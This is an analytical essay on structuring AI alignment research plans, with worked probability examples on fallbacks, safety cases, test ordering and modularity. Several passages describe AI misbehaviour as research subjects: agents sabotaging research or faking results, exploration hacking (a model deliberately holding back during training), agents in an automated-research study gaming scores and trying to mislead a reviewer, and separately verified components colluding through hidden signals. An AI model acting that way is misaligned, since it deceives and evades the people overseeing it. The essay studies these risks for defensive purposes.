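Suppose the four-part plan's fallback target, which needs only A, B and either C or D, is worth 30 points. The team reaches the fallback but not the full goal 17% of the time, which adds 5.2 points to the expected value. An independent second route to D would add exactly as much, but a fallback may cost far less than another team.

The designer has to choose the fallback target in advance, because a team that chooses it after failing can always describe whatever it has as the target.

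A fallback can give up much of what the original plan requires, as David Dalrymple's (davidad's) plan shows. In his plan, an AI system would propose actions, and people would use them only with a mathematical proof of safety in a formal model of the world. This idea led to the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose a less demanding relative of the plan and sum up the difference as "he wants proof; we only want transparency". They expect readable code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs about it.

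Segerie and Gédéon propose having language models write an AI system as an ordinary computer program, perhaps with a few small neural networks for narrow tasks. Every change would arrive as a pull request, a proposed edit that reviewers examine before it enters the program. Reviewers could see the system's goals, remove an unwanted feature without retraining everything, and trace when that feature first appeared. The proposal relies on heavy testing instead of proof, modeled on the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

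They give up some protection in exchange. The only way they know to rule out deep deception by a general superhuman system is formal proof inside enormous simulations. Their proposal instead takes as a working hypothesis that deep deception is unlikely enough to neglect. Someone who thinks deception is the main danger should therefore place little value on this fallback, even if the engineering works.

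Constructability is demanding too, because companies would have to keep powerful AI systems inside laboratories under an international agreement, contain the system that writes the code, and find a way to audit an enormous program. Dalrymple's plan also faces a serious coordination problem, so the fallback doesn't protect against every failure of the original. Suppose both plans need the same coordination, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that proofs have a 10% chance of working and readable code an independent 40% chance. The full plan then succeeds 5% of the time, and at least one of the two plans succeeds 23% of the time, which better engineering could raise to at most 50%.

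It is also unclear whether readable programs can match neural networks. Segerie and Gédéon point to the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points without deep learning while its code stayed about the same length. But nobody had solved Go or large-scale image recognition this way. To test the idea, Segerie and Gédéon built a small system that recognises one class of flower, mostly daisies, by combining separate networks for petals, central disks, leaves and stems.

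The system was right 76% of the time on a balanced set of pictures, where guessing would give 50% and an ordinary network of similar size reached 92%. Swapping the petal network for another one trained on slightly different data didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. This is modest evidence that people could repair one part of such a system without rebuilding the rest. The researchers sorted the training images by hand because the AI tools they tried were too unreliable, so this wasn't an end-to-end prototype.

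An outsider should be able to tell whether the team reached its fallback by using a test written in advance. For constructability, such tests could check whether people can understand the parts of a finished program and whether reviewers can keep up as it grows. The main drawbacks are that some work serves only the fallback and that the team may be tempted to settle for it early. The team also has to make sure that nobody mistakes readable code for code that has been proven correct.

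### Write the safety argument first

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Researchers can write one before they have the evidence, as though their agenda had succeeded, and look for the claims they can't yet support. Each unsupported claim then becomes a separate research problem.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, did this for a plan at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company, which it might sabotage, for example by faking results. To make the agent honest, the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge model that imitates human judgement decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying loses, because the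 opponent can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed.

After training, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, hands over something like a research paper, and loses everything else when the company resets the datacentre. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play this well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
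3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The safety case needs all four claims. For example, if claim 1 fails, the debaters may be holding back, and the proof that good play is honest doesn't apply to them. The last two claims depend closely on each other. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a project. With an error rate of 0.1% and independent errors, the chance of ten or more bad actions is less than one in a million. If the rate drifts to 1%, the chance is over 50%. A scheming system's errors wouldn't be independent, so a real safety case would need a more careful calculation.

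Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. One problem is "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater might, for example, hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Claim 1 therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of one a major gap.

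They list six early ideas for getting one:

- train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring
- sample many answers from a trusted model to see what the debater should have been able to find
- use the kind of heuristic explanations that ARC is working on
- look for structure in the weights which suggests that a little extra training data would change the reward a lot
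- study models that researchers have deliberately trained to hold back
- keep training one debater against a frozen copy of the other, and check whether the frozen one's reward falls

These six apparent alternatives may not be independent. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for looking inside the model, and only the ideas based on heuristic explanations and on structure in the weights clearly involve that. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 47%. If only those two could work, it would be 19%.

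They group the open problems into five areas. The last column of the table gives my judgement, not theirs, of how useful progress would be if the rest of the debate plan failed.

| Research area | Where it enters the argument | Use without the rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Better debate protocols | Claims 1 and 2 | Some, for other methods in which AI critics help human judges |
| Experiments on debate, human error and the deployment setting | Claims 1, 2 and 4 | High, since many developers train models on human ratings and need to know where raters go wrong |
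| Preventing exploration hacking | Claim 1 | High for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model might also hold back |
| Settings where a few errors could be disastrous | Extends claims 3 and 4 | Low, because this work builds on the simpler case |
| Getting from honest answers to aligned actions | Links the argument to its purpose | Low without an honest system |

Work on exploration hacking is less valuable on its own in training than in testing. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful when people trust the reward. If the reward is wrong, a model that explores thoroughly may only get better at earning it in ways nobody wanted.

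The offline datacentre might be the most widely useful part. For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, then try to show that the agent still can't do much damage. A company could use the same isolation, resets and checks for a research agent that has never taken part in a debate.

Writing the argument out also shows which requirements are less strict than they look. For example, the debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind works only for questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. It gives no answer to other questions, so if this condition often fails, the system is less useful but no less safe.

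This change mainly takes time from people who understand the whole plan, and much of their work may concern a system that nobody ever builds. The argument can also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using safety cases mostly to justify a finished system at deployment, when safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. Writing the safety case first avoids part of this problem, but only if the team revises it as results come in.

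The method has worked if people take on the gaps as projects. That happened at least within the institute, which based the alignment section of its research agenda on the sketch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), written by three of the sketch's authors and Aleksandr Bowkis, argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it, because many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise. The research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The 2025 sketch already described reliable human judgement as one of the hardest requirements for claim 2. The later argument is a reason to treat reliable human judgement as a research problem in its own right, whether or not developers use debate.

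### Hand over the parts with a clear measure of success

Outsiders can test some sub-results without understanding the rest of the agenda. In ARC's contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, for example, anyone can compare an estimate with the result of a very large sample. If the test is good enough, AI agents can do much of the work.

Chen and colleagues tried this on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and shared the result with the others. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model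 or use benchmark data.

Chen and colleagues put most of their design effort into the measure. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the possible improvement it achieved on them. This score is zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve, so a method that achieves 90%, 60% and 0% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks scores zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more benchmark secret from the agents.

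On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained baseline on the secret benchmark. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a team that hands over a part with a single test may get back a method that only improves the score on that test.

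For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the best of many attempts is valuable when they really differ in quality, which is part of Baldwin and Clark's option value, but it also selects for luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of measurement noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

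Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most about $960, not counting the training hardware. Building and validating the benchmarks and preventing cheating takes more resources. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported none of the methods from these 39 attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

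In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet was optimising for the Petri score in this test, so the score is weaker evidence about generalisation than the secret benchmarks were. It also covers only the ten failures.

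Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to problems that people can already measure. Agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and progress will be slower if it appears only after days of work. In the debate plan, a team could probably hand agents the search for ways to detect models that researchers had trained to hold back, because the team would know the right answers. It couldn't hand them the question of whether debate leads judges to the truth on matters that nobody can check.

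Handing over a part has worked if the result holds up on a test that nobody optimised for and the original team can use it. Even then, the gain for a conjunctive plan is limited. If agents raise the chances of A and B from 60% to 95% each, the chance of full success rises from 13% to 32%. It can't exceed 36% until someone makes progress on C or D, which may be the parts nobody knows how to measure.

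## Choosing which part to work on first and when to stop

A team working on the four-part conjunctive plan might achieve A, B and C over three years and then find that D is impossible. If it had started with D, it could have abandoned the plan in the first year. The order changes how much work the team does before it learns that the plan has failed, and which results it has if time runs out. It doesn't change the chance that all four parts succeed, as long as the team has time to attempt them all.

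### Finding out cheaply that a plan won't work

Suppose a plan needs both A and B, and the team can test whether each will work. Testing A takes 1 unit of resources, and A has a 90% chance of passing. Testing B takes 4 units, and B has a 30% chance of passing. The team stops at the first failure because the plan can no longer succeed.

If A goes first, the team always spends 1 and goes on to spend 4 on B in 90% of cases, for an average of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If B goes first, the average is 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3. The chance of passing both tests is 27% either way. The team spends less on average by starting with B, even though B takes four times as much as A, because B fails 70% of the time and the team can then skip A.

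To get a general rule, write c for a test's cost, p for its chance of passing and q = 1 − p for its chance of failing. A should come before B if

c_A + p_A × c_B < c_B + p_B × c_A

Collecting the terms gives c_A × q_B < c_B × q_A, or

c_A / q_A < c_B / q_B

The team should therefore start with the test that has the lowest ratio of effort to probability of failure. The ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10 for A and 4 / 0.7 ≈ 5.7 for B, so B comes first. The rule also works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the effort spent on earlier tests or the chance of reaching later ones, since the team continues only if both pass. Any list that breaks the rule can therefore be reordered to take less expected effort by swapping neighbours until the ratios run from lowest to highest.

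The rule comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews research on such tests in *Sequential testing problem* and credits the rule to a 1972 paper by R. Butterworth on finding faults in machines.

"Start with the riskiest part" is good advice only when the tests take about the same effort. If testing B took more than seven times as much effort as testing A, A should go first, although B is seven times as likely to fail. When the parts are equally likely to succeed, the one that takes the least effort to test should go first. For four parts with a 60% chance of success each, and tests that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of effort, the average total is 4.1 units in increasing order of effort and 6.7 in decreasing order.

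A team can often save more effort by inventing an easier test than by reordering the ones it has. Suppose a quick experiment that takes 0.5 units of effort would catch half of B's failures and never raise a false alarm. Its ratio of effort to the chance of finding a failure is 0.5 / 0.35, or about 1.4, so it goes first, and the average total effort falls from 4.3 to 3.4 units.

### Backups, prerequisites and shared assumptions

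If A and B are alternative routes to the same result, the team stops at the first success, so it should start with the route that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success. Here that is A, with a ratio of 1.1 compared with 13.3 for B. When a goal needs some minimum number of parts to succeed, the best next test is one that ranks high on both lists.

A requirement that has a backup should usually come late. The fallback target from the four-part plan needs A, B and either C or D. If each test costs 2 and passes 60% of the time, A and B each have a ratio of 5. The team can treat C and D as a single test that costs 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 on average and fails 16% of the time, which gives a ratio of 17.5. Ünlüyurt reports that this method gives the best order for simple structures like this one but can do arbitrarily badly when requirements and alternatives are nested more deeply.

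Coolen, Wei and colleagues study research projects with the same structure in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*. Their projects need every "module" to succeed, and a module succeeds if at least one of its activities does, so what they call modular is a conjunctive plan with backups. When a plan can have any structure, *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) proves that finding the cheapest strategy is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

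Prerequisites can also change the order, because an easy test may deserve priority if a decisive one depends on it. ARC, for example, can't test whether its estimator handles the structure in trained networks until it has an estimator. Suppose the team can't test B until A has passed, and the plan has another required test that costs 4 and passes half the time. That test's ratio of cost to chance of failure is 8, so it would normally come before A. But A and B together cost 4.6 on average and fail 73% of the time, a ratio of 6.3, so the pair should go first. The average total cost is then 5.7, compared with 6.3 if the other test goes first.

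The rule assumes the tests are independent. In the common-cause example, the chance that all four parts succeed is below 1% if the shared assumption is false. A team that can test the assumption directly with modest effort should do so before working on any of the parts, because there is a 50% chance it will learn that the plan will almost certainly fail.

### When a usable result should come first

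The case for starting with B depends on the team skipping A if B fails. If A is useful on its own, the team will want to do A anyway, so the order should change.

Suppose A takes one month and B takes four, with the same chances as before. Each month costs 2 points, full success is worth 100 points, and B alone is worth nothing. The table shows the expected value, after costs, of starting with A and of starting with B. It covers the cases where A alone is worth nothing and where it is worth 20 points, each with and without a 30% risk that the money runs out after four months.

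| Situation | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A worth 0 alone, funding secure | 17.8 | **18.4** |
| A worth 0 alone, 30% risk of a cut | 10.2 | **10.5** |
| A worth 20 alone, funding secure | **30.4** | 29.6 |
| A worth 20 alone, 30% risk of a cut | **24.5** | 18.3 |

The testing rule gives the right answer in the top two rows and the wrong one in the bottom two. When funding is secure, A needs to be worth only about 1 point on its own to go first, because the two orders cost nearly the same. The order matters much more when funding might be cut. If the money runs out after four months, a team that started with B has no usable result, while a team that started with A has a 90% chance of one.

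But a part that yields a usable result shouldn't always go first. If A took ten months instead of one, its stand-alone value wouldn't justify the time spent on it. A team with secure funding should then test B first again, for an expected 13.0 points, compared with 12.4 if it started with A.

Funders can also create a deadline by losing patience. Ünlüyurt describes a related scheduling problem in which each completed job earns something, but a failed job blocks the machine for all the jobs after it. A funder who withdraws after the first failure has the same effect. If A and B are worth 10 points each and there is no completion bonus, starting with A earns an average of 9 + 2.7 = 11.7 points before costs, and starting with B earns 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. Swapping neighbours again gives the rule of starting with the part that has the highest v × p / q, where v is the part's value. Parts that are likely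 to fail tend to go last under this rule, but first in a pure conjunction.

### Testing whether the parts fit together

Four parts can each pass their own tests and still not work together. Fitting together is therefore a further requirement, and a team that builds the parts separately finds out last whether the plan meets it. An end-to-end prototype, which is a small, crude version of the whole plan, can show much earlier whether the parts fit. If the prototype takes little effort to build and is quite likely to fail, the testing rule places it near the start of the work.

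People have argued about this over davidad's plan to require proofs of safety. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains the plan and includes a roadmap. The first stage, scheduled for the third quarter of 2023, included a toy "Super Mario" based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for planning with several models of the world at once and preparing for the worst case. The researchers would then apply the same approach to electricity grids.

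A sceptical commenter, apparently writing in 2024 or early 2025, objected that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, for example through funding for logicians and category theorists. The commenter doubted that anyone could simulate the world well enough, prove the necessary properties, or get developers to accept the extra cost. Even a provably safe robot factory, which seemed a minimal thing for useful AI to run, struck the commenter as implausible under the plan. The commenter wanted minimal prototypes that addressed the main doubts, and expecting them to fail was a reason to build them sooner. Supporters who expected success also had a reason to build them sooner, because a working prototype would surprise many people.

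One of the explainer's two authors reviewed the plan's progress at around the same time. Dalrymple was by then running the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder. The reviewer thought Dalrymple had done much better than expected at raising money and building coalitions, but marked the toy Super Mario "Nope", arguing that if the toy was simple, someone should have built it by now, and if it wasn't, people needed to know that. People at the AI Objectives Institute had tried something, but the reviewer knew of no public result. The lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending more agendas of this kind to policymakers.

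The toy also lacked a clear specification. Another commenter had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, but neither they nor the researcher who taught them could work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be. Someone guessed that it meant running the plan's whole safety system inside a video game, and thought ARIA was skipping games in favour of physical systems such as power grids. A later update pointed to a new ARIA funding call for largely self-contained prototypes in increasingly advanced environments, such as Atari games. ARIA had therefore come to support the kind of test the sceptic and the reviewer had argued for, but a funding call doesn't show that anyone built a working prototype.

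There is a case for starting with theory. Kolly and Segerie thought the main bottleneck was the lack of a mathematical language general enough to combine models from different sciences, and a toy built without one might test the wrong thing. But the roadmap put the toy and the theory in the same quarter, so the plan evidently didn't require finishing the theory first.

A prototype is most useful if it tests the step that people doubt. Suppose an assessor gives a plan a 10% chance of working, and a sound plan would produce a working prototype 95% of the time.

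| Chance that the toy works even if the plan is unsound | Plan's chance if the toy works | Plan's chance if the toy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (an easy toy) | 13% | 2% |
| 20% (a toy that tests the doubtful step) | 35% | 1% |

A Super Mario game is probably closer to the first row for the sceptic's doubt about simulating the world, because programmers wrote its rules and a modeller can copy them. It would be a better test of whether the modelling, proof and training tools work together.

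### Writing the stopping rules in advance

According to *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments*, research on project planning typically ignores the risk that an activity fails and produces plans only for scenarios in which the project succeeds. A team that hasn't decided in advance what to do if an activity fails has to decide just after the failure, when its members have jobs and reputations to protect.

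The structure of a plan already determines some of its stopping rules. In the four-part plan with a fallback target, they are:

| What fails | What remains possible | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Neither the full goal nor the fallback | Ends the plan |
| Only C or only D | The fallback | Switches to the fallback |
| Both C and D | Neither | Ends the plan |

A team that ends the plan can still finish any part that is useful enough on its own to justify the remaining work.

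An unsuccessful attempt rarely proves that a part is impossible, so it is often unclear whether the part has failed. In the earlier purely conjunctive plan, B takes four months and each month of work subtracts 2 points. Suppose B has a 37.5% chance of being achievable and, if it is, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, which gives the 30% used earlier. After one failed attempt, the chance that B is achievable is still about 11%. A second, equally good attempt would have an 8.6% chance of success and, because A would still have to succeed too, would be worth 7.7 points on average. The work, including A if B succeeded, would subtract about 8.2 points, so the team should stop. If the full goal were worth 200 points, the team should try again. The months already spent on the first attempt don't affect either decision.

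A stopping rule needs both a result to check for and a date to check it. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for work on the computing tools and human interfaces in Safeguarded AI. The work would last 27 to 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12. If a team spends evenly over 30 months, stopping at that point saves 60% of its grant. But a team can nearly always point to some progress after a year, so the funder and the team should agree beforehand on what would count as a "no". Christiano, for instance, expects to learn within 6 to 12 months if ARC's approach is failing, and his colleague considers continued failure to find good toy examples a warning sign. Together, that date and that sign would make a usable stopping rule.

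Funders can also divide the money into phases instead of setting a single decision point. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of applications and £8.4 million on a second about a year later. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams in its cybersecurity call will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system those teams verify. Frequent checks like these limit how long a team can continue with a failed part, but they don't protect the team from a change in the funder's strategy, such as the one that led ARIA to cancel the programme's machine-learning area.

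The trigger for a fallback target should include the latest date on which the switch still makes sense. If the fallback takes nine months and the deadline is in month 24, the team has to switch by month 15, even if the main route hasn't clearly failed. In davidad's plan, for example, the team could switch to readable code without proofs if nobody has proved a useful safety bound for an AI system in a simple game by an agreed date. The reviewer also saw readable code without proofs as a way for the plan to "decay gracefully".

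Some parts should wait because other people will probably supply them. One of the roadmap's early projects was to train language models to describe systems in PRISM, a formal language that lets software check the systems' properties. The reviewer judged that this was more or less available already and would be solved without special effort. If others have an 80% chance of supplying a part in time, and the team's own attempt has an independent 60% chance, the attempt raises the total chance to 92%. The same effort on a part that nobody else is working on raises its chance from zero to 60%.

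Waiting for others to supply a part is risky if their version comes late or in a form the team can't use. The team should name the people it expects to supply the part, ask whether they plan to, and set a date for starting its own version. Otherwise, several teams may each leave the same part to the others.

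## When splitting a plan makes it worse

Some conjunctive plans are better left whole. In the earlier four-part example, full success was worth 100 points, and giving each part an outside user raised the plan's expected value from 13.0 to 19.8 points, even though the extra work lowered each part's chance of success from 60% to 57%. If full success is worth 1,000 points, the same change lowers the expected value from 129.6 to 114.9.

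### The break-even chance

Let V be the value of full success and p each part's chance after the rebuild. The undivided plan is worth 0.6⁴ × V, or 0.1296V. In the rebuilt plan, each part is worth 5 on its own, so the completion bonus is V − 20. By the payoff formula for stand-alone values and a bonus, the two plans are equally good when

20p + (V − 20)p⁴ = 0.1296V

If V is 100, rebuilding is worthwhile as long as each part's chance of success, p, stays above about 46%. If V is 1,000, p has to stay above about 59%.

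The threshold rises because the benefit of rebuilding stays the same while the damage from lower chances grows with V. If each part's chance stayed at 60%, rebuilding would add 9.4 points whatever the value of full success, since the stand-alone values count only when the team misses the full goal. But lowering all four chances from 60% to 59% reduces the expected value by about 0.84% of V, which is 0.8 points when V is 100 and 8.4 points when V is 1,000.

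The starting chance matters too. The table shows how far each part's chance can fall before rebuilding stops paying.

| Each part's chance in the undivided plan | Break-even if full success is worth 100 | Break-even if full success is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 24% |
| 60% | 46% | 59% |
| 90% | 88% | 89.8% |

A team whose parts will probably all work gains little from splitting its plan and could lose a lot by diverting effort to it. If success is unlikely, the team can divert a lot of effort to splitting and still benefit overall. A closer deadline that lowers every part's chance of success strengthens the case for splitting, provided that somebody can still use the separate results in time.

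Correlation between the parts has the opposite effect. If full success is worth 100, the parts share the common cause from the earlier example, and the extra work lowers the 90% and 30% chances in the same proportion, the break-even average rises from 46% to 57%. Correlation makes full success more likely, so the team has more to lose.

A team can prepare some parts for outside users and not others. Suppose full success is worth 1,000 points, and preparing A would lower A's chance of success from 60% to 59.5%, while preparing D would lower D's from 60% to 55%. Preparing only A raises the plan's expected value by 1.3 points, while preparing only D lowers it by 8.6.

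This reasoning holds only if the extra work takes up the research team's own time. If a funder pays somebody else to package the results, the chances of success may hardly fall. The parts must also be worth something alone, which people who think a near miss is as bad as complete failure will often deny.

### Safety that no single part has

The objection is strongest when each part of the plan checks one piece of an AI system. In its 2026 account of its plans, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its kind of analysis as taking a frightening object apart into pieces that can't conspire. ARC starts with a method it calls extremely bad, which is to inspect a network one neuron at a time and conclude that the network is honest if nothing is wrong with any of them. Even a deceptive network would pass, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and deception, like all thinking, lies in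 how the components interact.

Each piece must therefore be harmless by itself and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that the pieces be simple and independent. A neuron is simple once we know the activity that feeds into it, but it isn't independent, because its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

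Two quantities are "independent" here if a clever observer with limited computing power would see no connection between them. In one of ARC's examples, such an observer might give a party a 52% chance of winning the next election and the trillionth digit of π a 50% chance of being even, and treat the two as unrelated. Many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from terms that are uncorrelated in this sense, so the errors partly cancel. If an estimate adds 10,000 terms, each with a typical error of 1, the total error is typically about 100 when the terms are uncorrelated, but 10,000 when they all err in the same direction.

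The same problem affects parts that people verify separately. Suppose an AI system does serious harm only if parts A and B both misbehave on the same input, and separate tests correctly show that each misbehaves on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, harm occurs on one input in a million. If A's output contains a signal that B responds to, they might always fail together, in which case harm occurs on one input in 1,000. The separate test results are the same in both cases.

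Testing the parts in combination helps when there are few of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Designers can also restrict what the parts send each other. A part that can answer only yes or no sends at most one bit per message, although 1,000 messages can still carry 1,000 bits.

A plan built on separately verified parts therefore also needs some reason to believe that the parts can't coordinate. This requirement belongs on the dependency map with the others. If each of the four parts has a 60% chance of success, and there is an even chance of showing that they can't coordinate, the chance of full success falls from 13% to about 6.5%.

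ARC's own method takes systems apart, so this isn't an argument against doing that. Checking one part can catch ordinary faults, such as a wrong calculation, even if nobody checks the rest. But an assessor who credits a verified part on its own for catching accidents shouldn't also credit it for ruling out deception, because that value belongs in the completion bonus.

The argument is also about dividing an AI system rather than dividing the research on it. Four teams could each study the whole network with a different method, and their results might be useful separately even though the network's safety isn't a property of any one part of it.

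### Patents and breakthroughs

More evidence about splitting comes from engineering than from alignment. Changing one component of a modular product has little effect on the others, but the components of a coupled product depend heavily on each other, so small changes can have very large effects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* gives the example of silicon, where an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change the electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000. According to the article, modular designs make research more predictable but tend to produce small improvements, whereas coupled designs are riskier and more likely to produce breakthroughs.

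In *The dangers of modularity*, Fleming and Sorenson (2001) concluded from US patent data that breakthroughs are more likely to come from designs with interdependent parts. They treated each invention as a combination of existing technologies, used earlier combinations to estimate how strongly those technologies depend on each other, and counted later citations as a sign of usefulness.

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, the simulation study discussed earlier that warns against over-splitting, cites the same researchers' work for a milder finding, that intermediate levels of modularity tend to produce the most useful inventions. Both findings can be true because the design with the best average may not have the best chance of an extreme result. Suppose modular inventions have an average value of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while coupled ones have an average of 8 and a standard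 deviation of 10. If values follow a bell curve, about 12% of the coupled inventions are worth more than 20, compared with fewer than one in a million of the modular ones.

This is a fairly weak reason for an agenda that needs a breakthrough to tolerate interdependence. Attempts that fail completely rarely lead to patents, so the data probably omit many coupled designs that failed. A failed safety method may also harm people who had no say in taking the risk, whereas a failed product costs its maker money.

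Citations are also an imperfect measure. *Patent citations reexamined* finds that a small minority of applications now generate a large majority of citations, and that patents resemble the ones they cite much less than they used to. It repeats several well-known innovation studies and shows that general assumptions about citations have misled the field. These changes are recent, so they probably affect the 2001 results less than they would affect a repeat of the patent study on new data.

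### A simulation of wrong splits

Patents can't show what would have happened if the same inventors had divided their work differently, but a simulation can. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated firms that each make 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions form five true modules of six decisions each, with strong dependencies within modules and a few weak ones between them. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and the ones linked to it. The firm's score is the average of these contributions.

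The firm's designers don't know the true structure. They divide the decisions into equal groups, anywhere from one group of 30 to 30 groups of one. In every round, each group picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if this would raise the group's own score, regardless of the effect on other groups. All the groups do this at the same time. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| How the designers divide the 30 decisions | Average score after 100 rounds |
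|---|---|
| One group | 0.663 |
| Five groups (the true structure) | 0.680 |
| Thirty groups | 0.565 to 0.575, rising and falling |

Measured from the average score of random decisions, about 0.5, the undivided firm improved about 90% as much as the correctly divided firm, and the most divided firm about 40% as much. Firms with three or six groups did about as well as the firm with five, but those with ten or more did significantly worse. When the split is too fine, each group's improvement disturbs the others, whose responses disturb it in turn. The firm with 30 groups made little progress after round 10.

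The undivided firm improves slowly because it tries only one change per round. At round 25 it was far behind the correctly divided firm. By round 1,000 it had reached a score of 0.685, slightly higher than the correctly divided firm's score at round 100. An agenda with a close deadline might not get that many rounds.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then let ten firms copy better-performing modules from each other. When firms only copied and didn't experiment, splitting too finely did less damage than splitting too little. When they did both, splitting too finely again did more damage. Each module too many lowered the final score by 0.0075, and each module too few lowered it by 0.0059. These rates are similar, but the number of modules can be too high by much more than it can be too low. At those rates, 25 modules too many would lower the score by about 0.19, while four too few would lower it by about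 0.02.

The study concludes that designers who don't know the true structure should lean towards integration, and that there should be no "promodularity" bias. This applies only partly to research. The simulated groups never talk to each other, whereas research teams can. The simulated groups also see immediately whether a change improves their own module, which safety researchers often can't. The simulation scores only the whole firm, so it is evidence about how to divide the work on a conjunctive goal, but not about whether an unfinished part would be useful to anyone else.

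Later studies give the underlying theory moderate support. The standard simulation of this kind is the NK model, in which each of N decisions depends on K others. Earlier tests of single predictions from the model had given mixed results. In *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, Ganco (2017) tested the full set of predictions, using the common patent-based measures of complexity. Ganco found that the fit was imperfect but better than people had thought, and noted possible limits on where the model and the measures apply.

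*Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* compares company profits in 135 industries between 1988 and 1996. It uses more than 1.93 million patents to measure interdependence by how often inventions use pieces of knowledge together. Profitability rose with interdependence up to a point and then fell. This is similar to the finding that intermediate levels of modularity produce the most useful inventions, but a company can profit from interdependence for other reasons, such as its products being hard to copy.

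### When nobody puts the parts together

The problem in the simulation also occurred when Intel designed its Itanium chip. According to a press account that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, a team of up to 500 people split into groups that each worked on one module without knowing quite how the modules would fit together. When an engineer first combined them in mid-1996, the layout was far too large to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing as the designs became more detailed.

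A new manufacturing process solved the size problem and delayed the project by a few months. When the engineers then began to speed up the slowest signals, many of their small changes upset the timing elsewhere on the chip, and a change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people. Splitting the work had saved time at the start, but the team later had to spend time on connections it had ignored.

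People tend to talk to those whose work they think is connected to their own. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin review 142 empirical studies of the prediction that ties between people will match the technical dependencies in their work. They argue that this match saves scarce mental effort. But if the designers divide the work in the wrong places, the people who most need to talk may have no regular reason to.

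In research, a finished part can become a paper, but the work of making two parts fit together is harder to publish, so a team may drift towards the publishable parts without deciding to. ARC's progress on estimation and its neglect of what to align an AI system to look a little like this. But ARC also has a good reason to focus on estimation, because it still learns something important from each new kind of estimator.

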